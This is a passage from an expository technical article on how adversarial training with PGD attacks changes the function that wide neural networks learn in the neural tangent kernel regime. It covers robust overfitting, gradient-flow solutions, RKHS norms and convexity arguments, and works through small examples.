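# How adversarial training changes the function a wide neural network learns

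## Adversarial training, gradient flow and the kernel regime

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network robust to small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. It fits the network to the nearby copy of each labelled example on which the network does worst, rather than to the example itself, and searches for that copy again whenever the network changes. The method was developed in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that look almost identical to ordinary ones but that the network gets wrong. For example, a classifier that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after every pixel has shifted by an amount too small to see.

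For most networks, nobody can write down the function that training produces, but very wide networks are an exception. As the layers grow wider and the training steps smaller, a network behaves more like a kernel method, an older kind of statistical model whose training has an exact solution. Comparing the solutions with and without adversarial examples makes it possible to study precisely how adversarial training changes the learned function.

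### The min-max objective

Take a network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, training examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ and a loss $\ell$ that measures how far an output is from its label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast adversarial training as a min-max problem. On a finite training set it reads

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

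The perturbation radius is $\epsilon$ (other papers write $\rho$ or $r$). For images the norm is usually $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel, and a common choice is $\epsilon=8/255$, eight of the 255 steps between black and white.

The inner maximum has no formula for a neural network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point inside the allowed region, takes a small step of size $\alpha$ that increases the loss, cuts the result back to the region, and repeats:

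$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big).$$

After a few PGD steps on $\delta$, the parameters take one ordinary gradient step with $x+\delta$ in place of $x$. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, but there is empirical evidence that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found many separate local maxima with nearly the same loss and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

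### Robust overfitting

Clean error is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network gets wrong. Robust error is the share it gets wrong when an attacker may perturb each test input within the radius. Experiments use PGD or a similar attack, which can miss perturbations that cause errors, so the measured robust error is a lower bound on the true one.

In ordinary deep learning, practitioners train for as long as they can afford, because test error tends to keep falling even after the network fits its training set perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training does not work this way. Soon after the first cut in the learning rate, robust test error reached its minimum. It then climbed for the rest of training while the robust loss on the training set went on falling. They named this robust overfitting, and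 it appeared on every image dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Radius ($\ell_\infty$) | Best robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

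The "best" column gives the lowest test error at any point in the run, so it slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, and the final ImageNet figure has a spread of almost nine points. Neither matters much because the effect is so large. Early stopping alone made plain PGD training about as good as TRADES, a newer method that had seemed a clear improvement (43.2% against a reported 43.4%). Robust overfitting still occurred with smoother learning-rate schedules and with larger networks, and no other single remedy tested beat early stopping.

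According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), robust overfitting remains a central failure mode of adversarial training, and early stopping and averaging the weights over training only partly relieve it. But in the experiments of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), robust overfitting disappeared under a reformulation in which the attacker and the network optimise different objectives.

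### Gradient flow in function space

Gradient descent moves the parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters follow a differential equation in a continuous training time $t$. For clean training with one output and the squared loss $L=\tfrac12\sum_i (f_\theta(x_i)-y_i)^2$, the equation is

$$\frac{d\theta_t}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta f_t(x_i).$$

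The parameters themselves are of little interest, and the chain rule turns this into a statement about the network's output at any input $x$:

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^n K_t(x,x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad K_t(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_t(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_t(x').$$

$K_t$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Each training point $x_i$ changes the output at $x$ in proportion to its current error multiplied by $K_t(x,x_i)$. Correcting the error at $x_i$ changes the output at $x$ a good deal if the parameter gradients at the two points point the same way, and not at all if they are perpendicular.

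This equation is exact at any width. If $X$ is the list of training inputs, $y$ is the vector of labels, and $K_t(X,X)$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between training points, then the vector of training errors $r_t=f_t(X)-y$ obeys $dr_t/dt=-K_t(X,X)\,r_t$. The loss changes at the rate $-r_t^\top K_t(X,X)\,r_t$, which is never positive, so it never increases. If the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix stays above some positive constant, the loss falls to zero exponentially fast. But $K_t$ depends on the current parameters, so in general one cannot solve the equation without also tracking every weight.

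### Why the kernel stays fixed

A network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons shows how width removes the difficulty. Let $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth nonlinearity and the $a_r$ and $w_r$ start as independent standard normal draws. Differentiating gives

$$K(x,x')=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m\Big[\sigma(w_r\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x')+a_r^2\,\sigma'(w_r\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_r\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Big].$$

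This is an average over $m$ independent neurons, so by the law of large numbers it converges as $m$ grows to a function that does not depend on the random draw.

During training, the gradient for each neuron carries a factor of $1/\sqrt m$, so over a fixed time each neuron moves by roughly that much. Its contribution to the output is scaled by a further $1/\sqrt m$, so that contribution changes by about $1/m$. Across $m$ neurons these changes add up to order one, which is how the network learns. But the kernel is an average over neurons, and each term shifts by about $1/\sqrt m$, so the kernel shifts by no more than about $1/\sqrt m$, which vanishes as $m \to \infty$.

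Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks of any depth. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, then quantified how the result depends on width. They compared the network with its linearisation, the first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters around their starting values, which is linear in $\theta$ but still nonlinear in $x$. If the limiting kernel matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue and the learning rate is below a threshold, both the change in the kernel and the gap between the two models stay of order $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ throughout training. In a test on 128 handwritten digits, the kernel changed even less, by an amount closer to order $1/\text{width}$.

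These guarantees concern one input at a time, which is a weakness when an attacker chooses the input. A network's prediction might converge to the kernel prediction at each fixed input as width grows, yet at every finite width there might still be nearby inputs where the two differ substantially. *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) rules this out for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$) by proving that convergence is uniform over a bounded region of inputs. The paper also proves that the limiting kernel matrix is invertible whenever the training inputs are distinct. For one-dimensional data, the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is proportional to the smallest distance between two training points, so two nearly identical inputs with different labels take a very long time to fit.

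All this comes from how the output is scaled, not from width alone. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any smooth model whose output starts near zero behaves like its linearisation when that output is multiplied by a large enough constant. They called this lazy training. With $1/m$ in place of $1/\sqrt m$ in the network above, and the learning rate adjusted to match, the neurons still move by an amount that does not vanish as $m$ grows.

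### The solution for clean training

Once $K$ is fixed, the equation for the training errors is linear and its solution is $r_t=e^{-K(X,X)t}\,r_0$. If the network outputs zero everywhere at the start, then $r_0=-y$. Substituting this into the equation for a general input and integrating over time gives

$$f_t(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-K(X,X)t}\big)\,y.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Multiplying the labels $y$ by $I-e^{-K(X,X)t}$ gives the network's predictions on the training set at time $t$, which are zero at $t=0$ and approach $y$ as $t\to\infty$. Multiplying by $K(X,X)^{-1}$ converts these predictions into one coefficient per training point, and multiplying by the row vector $K(x,X)$ gives the prediction at $x$. The prediction at every time $t$ is therefore a weighted sum of the functions $K(\cdot,x_i)$. Many papers average the loss over the training set instead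 of summing it, so their formulas have $t/n$ in place of $t$.

This analysis assumes that the network's output is zero at initialisation. An ordinary random start adds the term $f_0(x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}(I-e^{-K(X,X)t})f_0(X)$, a remnant of the initial function that training removes at the training inputs but generally not elsewhere. Theorists avoid this term by subtracting an identically initialised copy of the network, so that the two outputs cancel at initialisation. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews a result suggesting that this choice matters, because in the kernel regime the random remnant alone limits how fast test error can fall with more data, no matter how smooth the true function is.

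The exponential also determines the order of learning. Let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be the eigenvectors of $K(X,X)$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_n$. Each $u_j$ is a pattern of values across the training points. By time $t$ the network has fitted a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda_j t}$ of the labels' component along $u_j$, so it learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the network learns the first pattern, which is nearly constant across the digits, about 42 times as fast as the second. They took this as an argument for early stopping, because noise tends to dominate the slow patterns.

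### The limit and its norm

As $t\to\infty$ the exponential vanishes, leaving $f_\infty(x)=K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y$. This function fits every label exactly, as do infinitely many others. We can describe which of them gradient flow reaches using the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of $K$. The space contains all finite sums $f=\sum_i c_i K(\cdot,z_i)$, for any points $z_i$, and their limits. The inner product of $K(\cdot,z)$ and $K(\cdot,z')$ is $K(z,z')$, so the squared norm of such a sum is $\|f\|^2=\sum_{i,j}c_i c_j K(z_i,z_j)$. The inner product of any $f$ in the space with $K(\cdot,x)$ is therefore $f(x)$.

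The norm measures complexity in the kernel's own terms. If the kernel has eigenfunctions $\psi_j$ with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, then $f=\sum_j b_j\psi_j$ has squared norm $\sum_j b_j^2/\mu_j$, which makes the slowly learned patterns expensive. It also limits how much a perturbation can do, since the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le\|f\|\,\sqrt{K(x+\delta,x+\delta)-2K(x+\delta,x)+K(x,x)}.$$

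Clean gradient flow from a zero start converges to the minimum-norm interpolant $f_\infty$, the function with the smallest norm among all those in the space that fit the labels. If $g$ also fits the labels, then $g-f_\infty$ is zero at every training input. Because $f_\infty$ is a weighted sum of the functions $K(\cdot,x_i)$, its inner product with $g-f_\infty$ is a weighted sum of those zeros. Hence $\|g\|^2=\|f_\infty\|^2+\|g-f_\infty\|^2$, which exceeds $\|f_\infty\|^2$ unless $g=f_\infty$. Similarly, in linear regression with more parameters than data, gradient descent from the origin finds the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest norm. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) work through this case in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*.

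The norm of $f_\infty$ can still be large, even though it is the smallest among interpolating functions. Its square is $y^\top K(X,X)^{-1}y$, and noisy labels generally have some component along every eigenvector of $K(X,X)$, including those with tiny eigenvalues, where the inverse multiplies the squared component by a huge factor.

### Two training points

Let there be two training inputs with

$$K(X,X)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad y=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

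The eigenvectors are the shared pattern $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 1.5, and the difference pattern $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 0.5. The labels contain half of each, so the outputs at the two training points are

$$f_t(x_1)=1-\tfrac12e^{-1.5t}-\tfrac12e^{-0.5t},\qquad f_t(x_2)=\tfrac12e^{-0.5t}-\tfrac12e^{-1.5t}.$$

| $t$ | $f_t(x_1)$ | $f_t(x_2)$ | Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ | $\lVert f_t\rVert^2$ |
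| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.192 | 0.652 | −0.135 | 0.356 |
| 2 | 0.791 | 0.159 | 0.949 | −0.315 | 0.701 |
| 5 | 0.959 | 0.041 | 1.251 | −0.585 | 1.176 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 4/3 | −2/3 | 4/3 |

The second output starts at its correct value, 0, but training first moves it away. The shared pattern grows three times as fast as the difference, so raising the output at $x_1$ also raises the output at $x_2$, which peaks at about 0.192 near $t=1.1$ before the slower pattern brings it back down. Undoing this spillover requires a negative coefficient on $x_2$, and $x_1$ then needs a coefficient above 1 to compensate. A new input whose kernel values with the two points are 0.8 and 0.6 would end up with the output $0.8\times\tfrac43-0.6\times\tfrac23=\tfrac23$. The norm grows throughout training. Between $t=5$ and the limit, the squared norm rises by more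 than a tenth, while the first output gets only 0.04 closer to its label.

### Kernel regime and feature learning

In the kernel, or lazy, regime the parameters barely move, $K$ keeps its initial value, and training can only recombine features already fixed by the architecture and the random initialisation. In feature learning $K$ changes substantially, so the network's internal representation adapts to the task. The difference in performance can be large. On CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues got 89.7% test accuracy from a widened version of VGG-11, a standard image network, and 61.7% from the same network in the lazy regime. Part of that gap comes from optimisation, since the lazy version reached only 61.0% on its training set, and they cite a specially designed linearised network that got 77.4%. Lee and colleagues, however, found that a wide residual network and its linearisation followed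 very similar paths on CIFAR-10, so the kernel regime can be a good approximation at finite width. Still, Lavie and colleagues judge that networks in practice often operate far from the kernel limit. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, treat the contrast between lazy and "rich" (feature-learning) training as one of the simplifying limits on which a general theory can build. The boundary between the two regimes is not entirely sharp. According to *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025), infinitely wide networks that learn features can still yield kernel predictors, but with a kernel that has adapted to the data. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can define features that evolve even in the lazy regime.

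Adversarial training changes the clean derivation in one place, the loss, which now depends on $x_i+\delta_i(t)$, with $\delta_i(t)$ chosen against the current function $f_t$. The matrix of kernel values therefore changes during training even if the function $K$ does not, and the differential equation is no longer linear. This leaves open whether the flow still converges, what it converges to, and whether a network that stays close to its random initialization can be robust at all. In Fu and Wang's approximation (*Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, 2023), the effect of the perturbations fades with long training, which would explain robust overfitting. Hou, Peng and Yang (*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, 2026) found that even clean kernel training can be optimally robust if it stops early, while the minimum-norm interpolant is vulnerable. Both results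 assume a fixed kernel and a squared loss. In practice, adversarial training uses classification losses, under which the outputs never converge, and measurements show that the kernel changes substantially in real networks. It is harder to determine how much of the fixed-kernel account still holds under these two conditions.

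## How perturbed inputs enter the training dynamics

Adversarial training keeps the mechanism of clean training, in which the error at each training point changes the output everywhere, but it moves the points. Let $x_i'(t)$ be the input within radius $\epsilon$ of $x_i$ at which the current function $f_t$ has its largest squared error. The parameters descend the loss at these perturbed copies:

$$\frac{d\theta_t}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f_t(x_i'(t))-y_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta f_t(x_i'(t)).$$

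Multiplying by $\nabla_\theta f_t(x)$, as in the clean case, and holding $K$ fixed gives the adversarial flow:

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^n K\big(x,x_i'(t)\big)\,\big(f_t(x_i'(t))-y_i\big).$$

Fu and Wang derive the same equation for networks of finite width, with $K_t$ in place of $K$. The equation leaves out the dependence of $x_i'(t)$ on the parameters, as practitioners do. If $x_i'(t)$ really is the worst perturbed copy, leaving it out introduces no error, by Danskin's theorem (discussed below).

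The closed-form solution does not survive the change. The error at a perturbed copy changes because the function changes, and also because the copy moves:

$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(x_i'(t))=-\sum_{j=1}^n K\big(x_i',x_j'\big)\big(f_t(x_j')-y_j\big)+\nabla f_t(x_i')\cdot\frac{dx_i'}{dt}.$$

The last term does not appear in clean training, and the kernel matrix now depends on the current perturbed inputs. The worst-case point can also jump from one side of the ball to the other, and $dx_i'/dt$ does not exist at that moment.

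### Larger errors at shifted points

The perturbed copy changes the update in two ways. It makes the error larger, because the unperturbed input is itself one of the allowed choices and the worst choice can only be as bad or worse. Where $f_t$ is close to linear over the ball, the size of the error grows from $|f_t(x_i)-y_i|$ to about

$$|f_t(x_i)-y_i|+\epsilon\,\|\nabla f_t(x_i)\|.$$

Adversarial training gives more weight to training points where the function is steep. Steepness is measured by the Euclidean length of the gradient or, for an $\ell_\infty$ attack, by the sum of the absolute values of its components. A point that the network already fits exactly has no influence in clean training, but in adversarial training it still affects the network as long as the function slopes there.

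The copy also changes where the update comes from. The correction spreads out from $x_i'$, so inputs on that side of the training point receive more of it. Suppose the kernel is $K(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, there is one training point at $x_1=0$ with label 1, and the current function is $0.6+0.5x$ near that point. With $\epsilon=0.2$ the worst input is $-0.2$, where the output is 0.5. The rate at which the output rises is then:

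| Input $x$ | Clean training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.243 | 0.363 |
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.243 | 0.243 |

The clean update is symmetric and leaves the slope at the training point unchanged. The adversarial update raises the function on the low side 50% more than the clean update does, barely changes it on the high side, and reduces the slope at a rate of about 0.1. Adversarial training therefore flattens the function around the training point while fitting the label.

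### The functions the flow can reach

Integrating the adversarial flow from a zero start gives

$$f_t(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^t K\big(x,x_i'(s)\big)\,\big(y_i-f_s(x_i'(s))\big)\,ds.$$

In clean training, $x_i'(s)=x_i$ at all times, so the kernel function comes out of the integral and leaves one number per training point, its accumulated error. The coefficient $4/3$ in the earlier two-point example is one of these accumulated errors. Clean training therefore stays in the span of the $n$ functions $K(\cdot,x_1),\dots,K(\cdot,x_n)$, which is why its limit is the minimum-norm interpolant.

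In adversarial training, the learned function is a weighted sum (strictly, an integral) of kernel functions centred at every perturbed input the attack produced during training. There may be infinitely many such points, and $n$ coefficients are no longer enough to describe the function. It lies in the closed span of the kernel functions centred anywhere in the $n$ perturbation balls, but that space is usually infinite-dimensional, so the short proof that the limit has minimum norm no longer applies.

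For a small radius and a smooth kernel, a first-order expansion shows what the extra directions are. Writing $x_i'=x_i+\delta_i$,

$$K(x,x_i+\delta_i)\approx K(x,x_i)+\delta_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i}K(x,x_i).$$

In the example above, the expansion gives $K(1,-0.2)\approx0.485$, and the exact value is 0.487. *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* (Zhang and Li, 2023) bases its analysis on this expansion and on the space spanned by the kernel functions and their derivatives. For $n$ inputs of dimension $d$, that space has up to $n(1+d)$ dimensions. With 512 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, including the derivatives raises the maximum dimension from 512 to 401,920.

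The derivative functions control slopes in the same way that kernel functions control values, because the inner product of $f$ with $\delta\cdot\nabla_{x_i}K(\cdot,x_i)$ is $\delta\cdot\nabla f(x_i)$. Let $r_i=f_t(x_i)-y_i$ be the clean error and $u_i$ the unit vector along $\nabla f_t(x_i)$. The worst perturbation is then approximately $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(r_i)\,u_i$, and the flow becomes

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}\approx-\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\epsilon\|\nabla f_t(x_i)\|\big)\Big[\mathrm{sign}(r_i)\,K(x,x_i)+\epsilon\,u_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i}K(x,x_i)\Big].$$

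The first term in the square brackets corrects the value at $x_i$, as clean training does. The second pushes the slope at $x_i$ towards zero.

This expansion needs a smooth activation function. Zhang and Li assume that its error, measured in the RKHS norm, is at most of order $\|\delta\|^2$, and the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network violates that assumption. Moving the input by $\delta$ switches on or off a fraction of the neurons proportional to $\|\delta\|$, and each switch changes that neuron's parameter gradient by a fixed amount. The squared distance between $K(\cdot,x_i)$ and $K(\cdot,x_i+\delta)$ is therefore of order $\|\delta\|$, and the distance is of order $\sqrt{\|\delta\|}$. For example, a radius of 0.01 can move the kernel function by about 0.1. The exact flow is still well defined for such a kernel, but its derivative form is not.

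### Convexity and Danskin's theorem

The robust training loss, as a function of $f$, is

$$R(f)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i)-y_i\big)^2.$$

For any fixed perturbation, $f(x_i+\delta_i)$ is linear in $f$, so its squared error is convex in $f$. Maxima and sums of convex functions are convex, so $R$ is convex for any kernel and radius, as Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) note in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*. The difficulty lies entirely in the inner maximisation over inputs, which they also note is not concave and is generally intractable. Convexity in $f$ is equivalent to convexity in the parameters of the linearised network, but does not extend to those of the original network.

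Danskin's theorem (1967) gives the derivative of a maximum. The general form, which Mądry and colleagues state in an appendix, is that the rate of change of $\max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$ in any direction equals the largest rate of change of $g$ in that direction among the $\delta$ that attain the maximum. If only one $\delta$ attains it, the maximum is differentiable and its gradient is the gradient of $g$ with that $\delta$ held fixed. This is why the flow needs no term for the movement of $x_i'(t)$.

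With several worst points there is no gradient, but there are subgradients. A subgradient of $R$ at $f$ is any $p$ for which $R(g)\ge R(f)+\langle p,g-f\rangle$ for all $g$. Choose any worst point $x_i'$ for each example and set

$$p=\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i')-y_i\big)K(\cdot,x_i').$$

The robust loss of any function $g$ is at least its loss at these points, which by convexity is at least $R(f)+\langle p,g-f\rangle$. So $p$ is a subgradient of $R$ at $f$, and the adversarial flow $df_t/dt=-p_t$ is the subgradient flow of a convex function.

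When several perturbations of an input tie for the highest loss, a step that reduces the loss at one of these worst points may increase it at another. Mądry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that stepping against the gradient at any one worst point reduces the robust loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the robust loss rises at every learning rate. The original proof shows that the robust loss rises along the gradient and infers that it falls in the opposite direction, which is valid for a differentiable function but can fail at a tie.

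When several points in the perturbation ball tie for the largest error, gradient flow in continuous time still follows a unique path. *Density of Lipschitz functions and equivalence of weak gradients* (2011) recalls the standard result that a convex function on a Hilbert space has exactly one subgradient flow from each starting point, and that at almost every time this flow moves along the subgradient of smallest norm. At a tie, that subgradient is a weighted average over the tied points. Training starts with a tie, because a network that outputs zero everywhere has the same error at every point of the ball. The flow therefore first moves towards the smallest-norm average of kernel functions over the ball, rather than towards $K(\cdot,x_i)$.

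Latorre and colleagues turned the same idea into an algorithm that collects several adversarial examples and finds the weighted average of their gradients with the smallest norm. On CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster than PGD training early on, but PGD training still did better for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, which they could not explain. The method also rescales each gradient to unit length. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that on film reviews this rescaling alone raised a text classifier's average confidence on attacked inputs from about 86% to 99.9%. Such high confidence can make a model look robust when it is not. So careful handling of ties has not yet produced a clear practical gain.

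### Distance to a minimiser

Convexity gives a guarantee about the whole path. For any function $g$ in the RKHS, the subgradient inequality yields

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac12\|f_t-g\|^2=\langle p_t,\,g-f_t\rangle\le R(g)-R(f_t).$$

If $g$ minimises $R$, the right-hand side is never positive, so $f_t$ never moves further from any minimiser. In *A qualitative difference between gradient flows of convex functions*, Siegel and Wojtowytsch (2023) use the inequality to bound the speed of training. When training starts from zero, this gives $R(f_t)-\min R\le\|g\|^2/(2t)$. This bound is much weaker than the exponential decay of clean training, which relied on a fixed kernel matrix with a positive smallest eigenvalue. When inputs in the same ball tie for the largest loss, errors of opposite sign can partly cancel in $p_t$ and slow the flow, even if the loss is large.

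*Characterizations of Lojasiewicz inequalities and applications* (2008) cites a theorem of Bruck that subgradient flow on a convex function, even a non-smooth one, converges weakly to a minimiser whenever one exists. In an RKHS, weak convergence implies that the prediction $f_t(x)$ converges at every input $x$, because $f_t(x)$ is the inner product of $f_t$ with $K(\cdot,x)$. So with a fixed kernel and exact attacks, adversarial training on the squared loss converges to a function.

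Let $g^*$ be the minimiser of smallest norm. The flow starts at distance $\|g^*\|$ from $g^*$ and, by convexity, never gets further away, so its limit has norm at most $2\|g^*\|$. The limit need not equal $g^*$. Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, constructed a smooth convex function with a plateau of minimisers on which gradient descent does not reach the one nearest its starting point, and they credit Suggala and colleagues (2018) with a similar example for gradient flow. Clean kernel training avoids this because it never leaves the span of $n$ functions. Adversarial training is not confined in this way, so convexity alone does not determine its limit.

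Even the bound assumes that a minimiser exists. If the balls around the training points do not overlap, a function that equals each point's label throughout its ball has zero robust loss. Hou and colleagues show that the RKHS of the ReLU tangent kernels they study is equivalent to a Sobolev space, whose functions need only limited smoothness. This space contains such functions, so a minimiser exists. The RKHS of the Gaussian kernel does not contain them, because all its functions are analytic, and an analytic function that is constant on a ball is constant everywhere. The robust loss can then get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it. Siegel and Wojtowytsch prove that gradient flow still drives a convex loss to its infimum in such cases, though possibly arbitrarily slowly, and the norm of $f_t$ must then grow without limit.

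### The linear model

For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$, whose kernel is $K(x,x')=x\cdot x'$, the inner maximisation has an exact answer. A perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon$ changes the output by $w\cdot\delta$, which by Cauchy–Schwarz can take any value between $-\epsilon\|w\|$ and $\epsilon\|w\|$. The worst choice adds to the existing error, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\frac12\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\frac12\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\epsilon\|w\|\big)^2.$$

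Expanding the square gives the ordinary loss, a penalty $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\|w\|^2$ as in ridge regression, and a cross term $\epsilon\,|y-w\cdot x|\,\|w\|$. The cross term penalizes large weights more where the fit is poor.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) proves the identity for any norm on the perturbation, with the dual norm in place of $\|w\|$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack the dual norm is the sum of absolute weights, and training can leave the span of the clean inputs. With one training point $x=(2,1)$ and $y=1$, clean training from zero ends at $w=(0.4,0.2)$, a multiple of $x$. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 2, the robust loss under an $\ell_\infty$ attack is smallest at $w=(0.5,0)$, which is not a multiple of $x$. An $\ell_2$ attack perturbs along $w$ itself, so a flow that starts in the span of the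 data stays there.

For a general kernel, the identity becomes an upper bound. Let $\rho$ be the largest distance, in the RKHS norm, between $K(\cdot,x)$ and $K(\cdot,x+\delta)$ over allowed perturbations. By the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound, $f$ changes by at most $\rho\|f\|$ within the ball, so the robust loss at $x$ is at most $\tfrac12(|y-f(x)|+\rho\|f\|)^2$. Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) show that this expression is the exact worst-case loss when the attack can move the feature vector $K(\cdot,x)$ by $\rho$ in any direction, including directions that no change of input can produce. The bound is easy to minimise and gives a guarantee, but it can be loose. For example, if $f$ is constant across the ball, an input attack cannot increase the loss, but the bound still includes $\rho\|f\|$.

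### One training point

With $x=y=1$ in one dimension, the robust loss is $\tfrac12(|1-w|+\epsilon|w|)^2$. For $w$ between 0 and 1, the bracket equals $1-(1-\epsilon)w$, which falls as $w$ increases if $\epsilon<1$ and rises if $\epsilon>1$. The bracket grows as $w$ moves away from this interval in either direction. The minimum is therefore at $w=1$ when $\epsilon<1$ and at $w=0$ when $\epsilon>1$, and every $w$ from 0 to 1 minimizes the loss when $\epsilon=1$. At this radius the attack can first move the input to 0, where a linear function outputs 0 whatever its weight. Ribeiro and colleagues' general condition for the zero solution gives the same threshold.

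The flow is just as explicit. From $w=0$ with $\epsilon<1$, the worst input is $1-\epsilon$, where the output is lowest, so

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=(1-\epsilon)\big(1-(1-\epsilon)w\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{1-e^{-(1-\epsilon)^2t}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

The flow stops at $w=1$ because the input $1+\epsilon$, whose output is too high by $\epsilon$, becomes as bad as $1-\epsilon$. If the worst input stayed at $1-\epsilon$, the weight would converge to $1/(1-\epsilon)$, which fits the label at that perturbed point.

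| $\epsilon$ | Final $w$ | Final robust loss | Time to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | never exactly |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 | 2.84 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 2.77 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.405 | 10.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Below the threshold, the attack changes the path and speed of training, but training still converges to the clean solution. At that solution, a step against a worst-case gradient can increase the robust loss. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $w=1$, a step against the gradient at the input 0.5 raises $w$, a step against the gradient at 1.5 lowers it, and either step raises the robust loss. The smallest-norm subgradient is zero, with a weight of 3/4 on the gradient at the first input and 1/4 on the gradient at the second. Gradient descent with a finite step, using one worst-case input at a time, would oscillate around $w=1$ instead of stopping there.

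In this example the flow reaches a tie between worst points in finite time and stays there. Ties therefore cannot be ignored as Mądry and colleagues ignore the kinks of ReLU networks, by arguing that they have measure zero and so training will in practice never land on one.

### Approximate attacks and a moving kernel

A PGD attack finds a local maximum of the loss, whereas Danskin's theorem concerns global maxima. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply to adversarial training, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a badly suboptimal attack can give a misleading update. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is a global one over some smaller region, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region.

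The distance argument shows how much survives. Suppose the attack returns arbitrary points $z_i$ within the balls, and let $L_A(f_t)$ be the loss at those points. The same steps as before give

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac12\|f_t-g\|^2\le R(g)-L_A(f_t).$$

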